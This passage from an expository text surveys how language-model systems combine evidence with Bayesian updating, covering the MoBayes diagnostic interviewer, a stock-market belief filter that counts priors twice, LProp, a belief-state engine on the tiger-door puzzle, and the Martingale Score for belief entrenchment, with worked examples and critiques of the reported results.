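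*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that interviews patients and leaves the weighing of evidence to a Bayesian program separate from the language model. The language model puts questions into plain English and turns each answer into a symptom, a value and a weight, such as "fever, yes, 0.5". The Bayesian program holds a probability for each disease and a table of how often each disease produces each symptom.

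In Kesmen and colleagues' system, simple rules classify the clear answers. For the rest, the language model picks one of five confidence labels, and the program converts that label into a fixed weight. They use labels because language models are better at ranking degrees of confidence than at giving exact probabilities.

For an answer with weight c, the program mixes the usual likelihood with a neutral one that is the same for every disease:

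L(disease) = c × P(symptom | disease) + (1 − c) × 1.

Suppose that 90% of patients with influenza have a fever and 20% of those with a cold do (illustrative figures). A plain "yes" to fever gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 in favour of influenza. "I think I had a fever" gets a weight of 0.5, so the likelihoods become 0.95 and 0.60 and their ratio falls to about 1.6. If the two diseases started at even odds, the hedged answer raises the probability of influenza to 61%, compared with 82% for a plain "yes".

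This is Pearl's virtual evidence, with an imaginary event that is certain if the patient had a fever and has probability 1 − c if not. A weight of 0.5 therefore amounts to assuming that patients with a fever are twice as likely to say "I think so" as patients without one.

| Answer | Weight | Likelihood ratio, fever to no fever | Likelihood ratio, influenza to cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", "definitely" | 1.00 | unlimited | 4.5 |
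| Clear after some interpretation | 0.80 | 5 | 2.6 |
| "I think so", "maybe" | 0.50 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Only partly related | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Almost no information | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

The system's lowest label, "very unlikely", is misleading because an answer with that label barely changes the probabilities, rather than counting against a fever. The weight measures trust in the answer, which Richardson distinguished from the probability of the claim.

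At the other end of the scale, a weight of 1 makes the program condition on the fever itself rather than on the patient's report of it. This treats a firm "yes" as infallible, although people who are sure they had a fever are sometimes wrong. The weights are also the same for every symptom and every patient. A clinic could set better weights by comparing its patients' answers with their thermometer records.

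The program asks about each symptom only once, so it can't count a repeated hedge as new evidence, the way Garber's observer could count a repeated glance. But it assumes that symptoms are independent given the disease, so it counts fever and chills as two separate pieces of evidence even though they tend to occur together.

### Where the accuracy comes from

After each answer, MoBayes chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. It names a disease once its probability passes a threshold, and gives no diagnosis if no disease passes the threshold within a fixed number of questions. Kesmen and colleagues tested it on patients simulated by a language model from written profiles. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis was correct, with 50 patients in each test. The small models are GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

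| Source of the symptom statistics | Small GPT model with MoBayes | GPT-5.4 alone | Small Gemini model with MoBayes | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a million synthetic patient records | 78% | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, for cases based on a US medical exam | 76% | 60% | 78% | 66% |
| The large model in the comparison | 70% | 72% | 64% | 70% |

In the first test, the Bayesian program had an advantage over the large models working alone, because its statistics came from the same collection of synthetic records as the test patients. To remove this advantage, Kesmen and colleagues had each large model write the table of symptom probabilities itself and generated new patients from that table. The large models alone then did slightly better, GPT by one patient out of 50 and Gemini by three. This doesn't support the paper's general claim that MoBayes outperforms the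 large models whether its statistics come from records or from a language model.

The exam cases are more favourable to MoBayes because its statistics there came from a small model, although the list of symptoms came partly from patient descriptions supplied with the benchmark. On a larger set of 100 exam cases, however, a version of MEDDxAgent, a rival agent system, got 80% right, compared with 70% for MoBayes.

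The cost saving is clearer. On the synthetic records, an interview cost 1.4 cents with MoBayes and GPT-5.4-nano, and 19.6 cents with GPT-5.4 alone. Updating the probabilities and choosing a question took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

MoBayes also did better than a GPT model working alone when the simulated patients were confused, distrustful, rambling or overanxious. It named a disease in 97% of these cases, and 78% of those diagnoses were correct. The GPT model named one in 47% of cases, and 69% of its diagnoses were correct.

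None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the rule for hedges, because each one changes the whole system. The average weight was also about 0.9, so most answers counted almost fully.

Six versions of MoBayes with different language models made 83 wrong diagnoses in total. In 41 of them, the system had recorded at least three symptoms that were not in the patient's profile. The program gives a false but firm "yes" full weight and has no way to detect the error later.

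The probabilities were also too high. Diagnoses given a probability of at least 95% were right at least 95% of the time in only one of the six versions. In the other five, they were right 83% to 90% of the time, in samples of about 30 patients or fewer. Giving false answers full weight would produce this kind of overconfidence, and so would treating related symptoms as independent.

### A verdict used as evidence

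When a language model supplies statistics to MoBayes, it estimates how probable a symptom is given a disease, which is what Bayes' theorem requires. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, asks a language model the opposite question. His system tracks the stock market, which it takes to be in one of four states: "risk-on", "neutral", "risk-off" or "crisis". The model looks at each day's evidence and returns a probability q for each state. A filter starts from the previous day's probabilities, allows for the chance that the market has changed state, and combines the resulting prediction with the model's answer:

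new P(state) is proportional to predicted P(state) × q(state)^η.

The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model's probabilities affect the filter. At 0 they have no effect, and at 1 the filter uses them in full.

Where this method uses q, Bayes' theorem would use a likelihood, the probability of the evidence given the state. But q is the probability of the state given the evidence, so it may already account for how rare crises are. If it does, multiplying q by the filter's prediction counts the prior twice, because the prediction also accounts for that rarity.

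For example, suppose that the predicted probability of a crisis is 5%, or odds of 1:19, and that today's news is four times as probable in a crisis as otherwise. The new odds should be 4:19, or 17%. A well-informed language model that has the 5% figure will also output 17%. With η at 1, the filter multiplies 1:19 by 4:19 and gets 4:361, or about 1%. The filter cuts the probability of a crisis to about a fifth of its previous value, when the news should have more than tripled it.

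Tempering doesn't fix this, because it weakens both the evidence and the duplicated prior. With η at 0.5, the probability of a crisis still falls, to 2.4%. The two doctors made the same mistake when they multiplied their odds of 1:99, though neither had any evidence about the patient.

The remedy is to divide the model's odds by the odds it would have given without the news. Here the likelihood ratio is (4:19) / (1:19), or 4:1. Alternatively, the prompt could tell the model to treat all four states as equally likely before the news. If the model did, its answer would be proportional to the likelihood and the formula would be correct. Dixon's filter starts with equal probabilities for the four states, but the language model may still use different ones.

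Dixon proves that his formula gives the best trade-off between staying close to the predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and agreeing with the language model. In the proof, he assumes that q belongs in the trade-off. He also compares the model to an analyst whose view an investor combines with her own, but multiplying the two views counts any information they share twice.

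He tested the system on daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large companies and an American index fund. The probabilities of "risk-off" and "crisis" rose during the tariff dispute of spring 2025, and the probability of "crisis" rose again in June, when fighting between Israel and Iran escalated. "Neutral" had the highest probability on 84% of days, and "risk-on" never had the highest. The probability of "crisis" fell as low as about 1 in 44 million. A trading rule based on the probabilities earned 4.4% a year.

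Dixon counts the stability of these beliefs as a success of the filter, but it could also come from counting a prior twice, which favours whichever state is already ahead. His results can't distinguish between these explanations. He gives no value for η and doesn't compare the filtered model with the unfiltered one or with holding the fund. He also doesn't report how much computation the filter needs, though with four states it adds almost nothing to the computation needed to query the model.

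### Multiplying by a change

LProp, the system that Shi and colleagues built, responds to the change that new evidence makes. One language model reads some private material and passes on a list of possible answers. With each answer goes a weight and a set of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, which preserves some of what the model had worked out about it. A receiving agent then sees new evidence and revises the weights. In one version of the update,

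new weight is proportional to old weight × exp(D).

D is a small trained network's output for the new evidence minus its output for a reference, such as the question alone. If the new evidence is no different from the reference, D is 0 and the weights stay the same. Subtracting before taking the exponential amounts to dividing, which Dixon's filter doesn't do, so any prior that affects both outputs equally cancels out.

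But exp(D) has only the form of a likelihood ratio, because Shi and colleagues train the network to give correct answers high weights, not to estimate how probable the evidence is. Other versions of LProp mix the inherited weights with probabilities based on the new evidence alone. In those versions, training can partly correct for double-counting, at least on questions like those in the training data.

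The tests used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on four sets of questions. LProp answered more accurately than four rival methods in all eight combinations of model and question set. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 83% on a set of yes-or-no questions, against 79% for the best rival, but on mathematics both scored about 89%.

LProp's uncertainty estimates were also better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. On the yes-or-no questions, LProp gave a randomly chosen wrong answer higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the best rival and 50% for guessing.

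LProp processed the least text of the methods compared, averaging 61% less than a method in which the model writes out its uncertainty and reflects on it. Shi and colleagues caution that this does not imply an equal saving in time or memory. LProp also needs access to a model's internal activity, which many commercial services don't provide, and anyone who changes the model may have to retrain LProp's components.

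Some of LProp's lead may come from training, because its designers train the update on questions with known answers. Passing on the probabilities, but not the internal numbers, corrected fewer errors, so the internal numbers seem to help. However, if the training data contained only honest documents, LProp would give the clinic little protection against a forged referral letter.

### A tiger behind one of two doors

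Chattopadhayay and Halder avoid asking a language model for probabilities. Their Belief-State Engine is a program that does the updating with likelihoods from a model of the environment that the designer supplies. It shows the language model only the current belief state, and the language model chooses what to do. The update has the same two steps as the robot's when its door can move:

predicted P(new state) = sum over old states of P(new state | old state, action) × P(old state);

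new P(state) is proportional to P(observation | state, action) × predicted P(state).

The second step uses a true likelihood, so it doesn't count any evidence twice. Hiding the raw record from the language model should also help, because a model given both the belief and the observations behind it might count the observations again. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to test the effect of showing the model recent observations but did not do so.

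They first tried the engine on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Each listen loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of (0.85 × 10) − (0.15 × 100) = −6.5 points. A good player therefore listens again, since a second sound from the same side raises the credence to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7.

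In 40 games with the language model GPT-4o, the engine's agent listened 1.45 times on average before choosing and found the safe door in 38 games. An agent that saw only the latest observation and an agent that kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language both opened a door on the first turn every time, and each found the safe door in 32 games. The language model was at least using the numbers it saw, because when the researchers removed the step that takes in observations, the displayed belief stayed at 50:50 and the agent listened until time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

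The advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. In another run with the same settings, the engine's agent succeeded in 21 of 25 games, or 84%. A harder task simulated an attack on a network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure. The agent with written notes had the highest average score on that task, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

The abstract mentions six rival methods and claims improvements in both tasks. The reported results cover only two rivals, and they support the claim about scores only in the tiger task.

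For the six machines, the engine needs at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 multiplications per update, which is trivial. The language model used 1,270 tokens (word fragments) per tiger game, against 459 for the agent without a belief, mainly because it listened before choosing. In the network task it used 38% more. Preparation is the greater burden, because somebody has to supply the likelihoods. In the puzzle, listening is defined to be right 85% of the time, but nobody has a comparable figure for an unfamiliar web page.

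### A slope that should be zero

Most agents have no such engine, so researchers can only test whether what the model writes changes coherently. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on the martingale condition, which requires today's credence to equal the expected value of tomorrow's. The starting credence should therefore not predict the direction of a change.

They have a model reason about a question and record a belief between 0 and 1 at the beginning and at the end. Over many questions, they fit a straight line:

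change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If beliefs that start at 0.8 end at 0.88 on average, and those that start at 0.2 end at 0.12, the changes differ by 0.16 between starting points 0.6 apart, so M is about 0.27. A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident of whatever it already favoured, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

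The tests covered models from several families, including GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama, on three kinds of question: forecasts of future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Some models reasoned step by step, and others debated with a copy of themselves. The models were instructed to stick to their first opinion, instructed to challenge it, or given neither instruction.

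Entrenchment was widespread across models, topics and instructions. Cases more prone to it included GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning and forecasting. Where the right answers were known, higher entrenchment scores went with less accurate beliefs.

Earlier studies cited by He and colleagues had mixed results. Gupta and colleagues found that models that saw many coin tosses updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, even after starting with a biased prior. Falck and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that models learn in a Bayesian way from the examples in a prompt, and Qiu and colleagues found that models failed to update properly on what users revealed about their preferences over several rounds of conversation.

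### What the score can miss

A score of zero doesn't show that a model is coherent. If it raised every belief by 0.1, its changes would be perfectly predictable, but the line would be flat and M would be 0. A model that never updated its beliefs on what it read would also score 0.

A nonzero score does not prove incoherence either. The martingale condition concerns the agent's own expectations, whereas the test measures what happens on average in the world, and the two can differ when the agent's prior is wrong. One example is the earlier agent who is certain that a fair coin is biased. When her credence in the "2/3" hypothesis is 2/3, she expects it to stay there on average. But because the coin is fair, the next toss will take it to 4/5 or 1/2 with equal probability, for an average of 0.65. When her credence is 1/3, it rises to 0.35 on average. The line relating the average change to her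 current credence therefore has a slope of −0.1, although she conditions correctly.

Underconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster's 60% predictions come true 80% of the time. If she reads the results and becomes certain of them, her credence in those predictions will rise on average from 0.6 to 0.8, and her credence in their negations will fall from 0.4 to 0.2. She will get a large positive score for believing accurate reports.

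This explanation is unlikely to account for the forecasting results as a whole, because higher scores went with worse accuracy. A cautious forecaster who learned from good evidence should have become more accurate. The link between scores and accuracy is therefore better evidence of faulty reasoning than the slope alone is.

### Which number is the belief?

All these calculations need numbers for what the model believes. Researchers can ask the model to state a probability, use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next word, or infer its belief from what it does. The first two methods are often unreliable, so He and colleagues have a second language model, such as GPT-4o, read the first model's reasoning and assign the numbers. They report consistent results across several such judges. They say they measure the beliefs a model expresses, and they leave open whether it has beliefs as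 people do.

A judge can still affect the score. If a model always begins cautiously and ends firmly, as many human writers do, the judge may record 0.6 and then 0.9 when only the style has changed, making the model look entrenched. Random errors instead lower the slope, because when the judge puts a starting belief too high by chance, the measured change to the final belief comes out too low. Random errors alone therefore can't explain the positive scores.

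The agent with written notes in the tiger puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Chattopadhayay and Halder extracted its beliefs by searching its notes for probabilities, and recorded 50:50 when they found no usable one. Its recorded belief was 50:50 on average throughout. Yet it opened a door at once, and was right as often as the agent that relied directly on the sound. Its choices therefore suggest that it favoured one door, even though the search of its notes found no such preference.

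Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so part of an apparent update may be ordinary variation between runs. Researchers can average the answers over many runs, but that average describes the model together with the prompt and may not correspond to anything that guides a particular answer.

Tests like the Martingale Score are most useful when someone intends to use a model's numbers as probabilities. If a firm publishes a model's forecasts, a predictable drift in them is a fault regardless of what happens inside the model. Once the firm has measured the drift, it can correct it.

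MoBayes and the Belief-State Engine avoid this problem for the beliefs they track, because a program stores the probability of each disease or each door and anyone can inspect it. But MoBayes still has the problem when its language model assigns a label to a sentence such as "I think I had a fever". The label depends on how the model interprets the sentence, which nobody can inspect in the same way.
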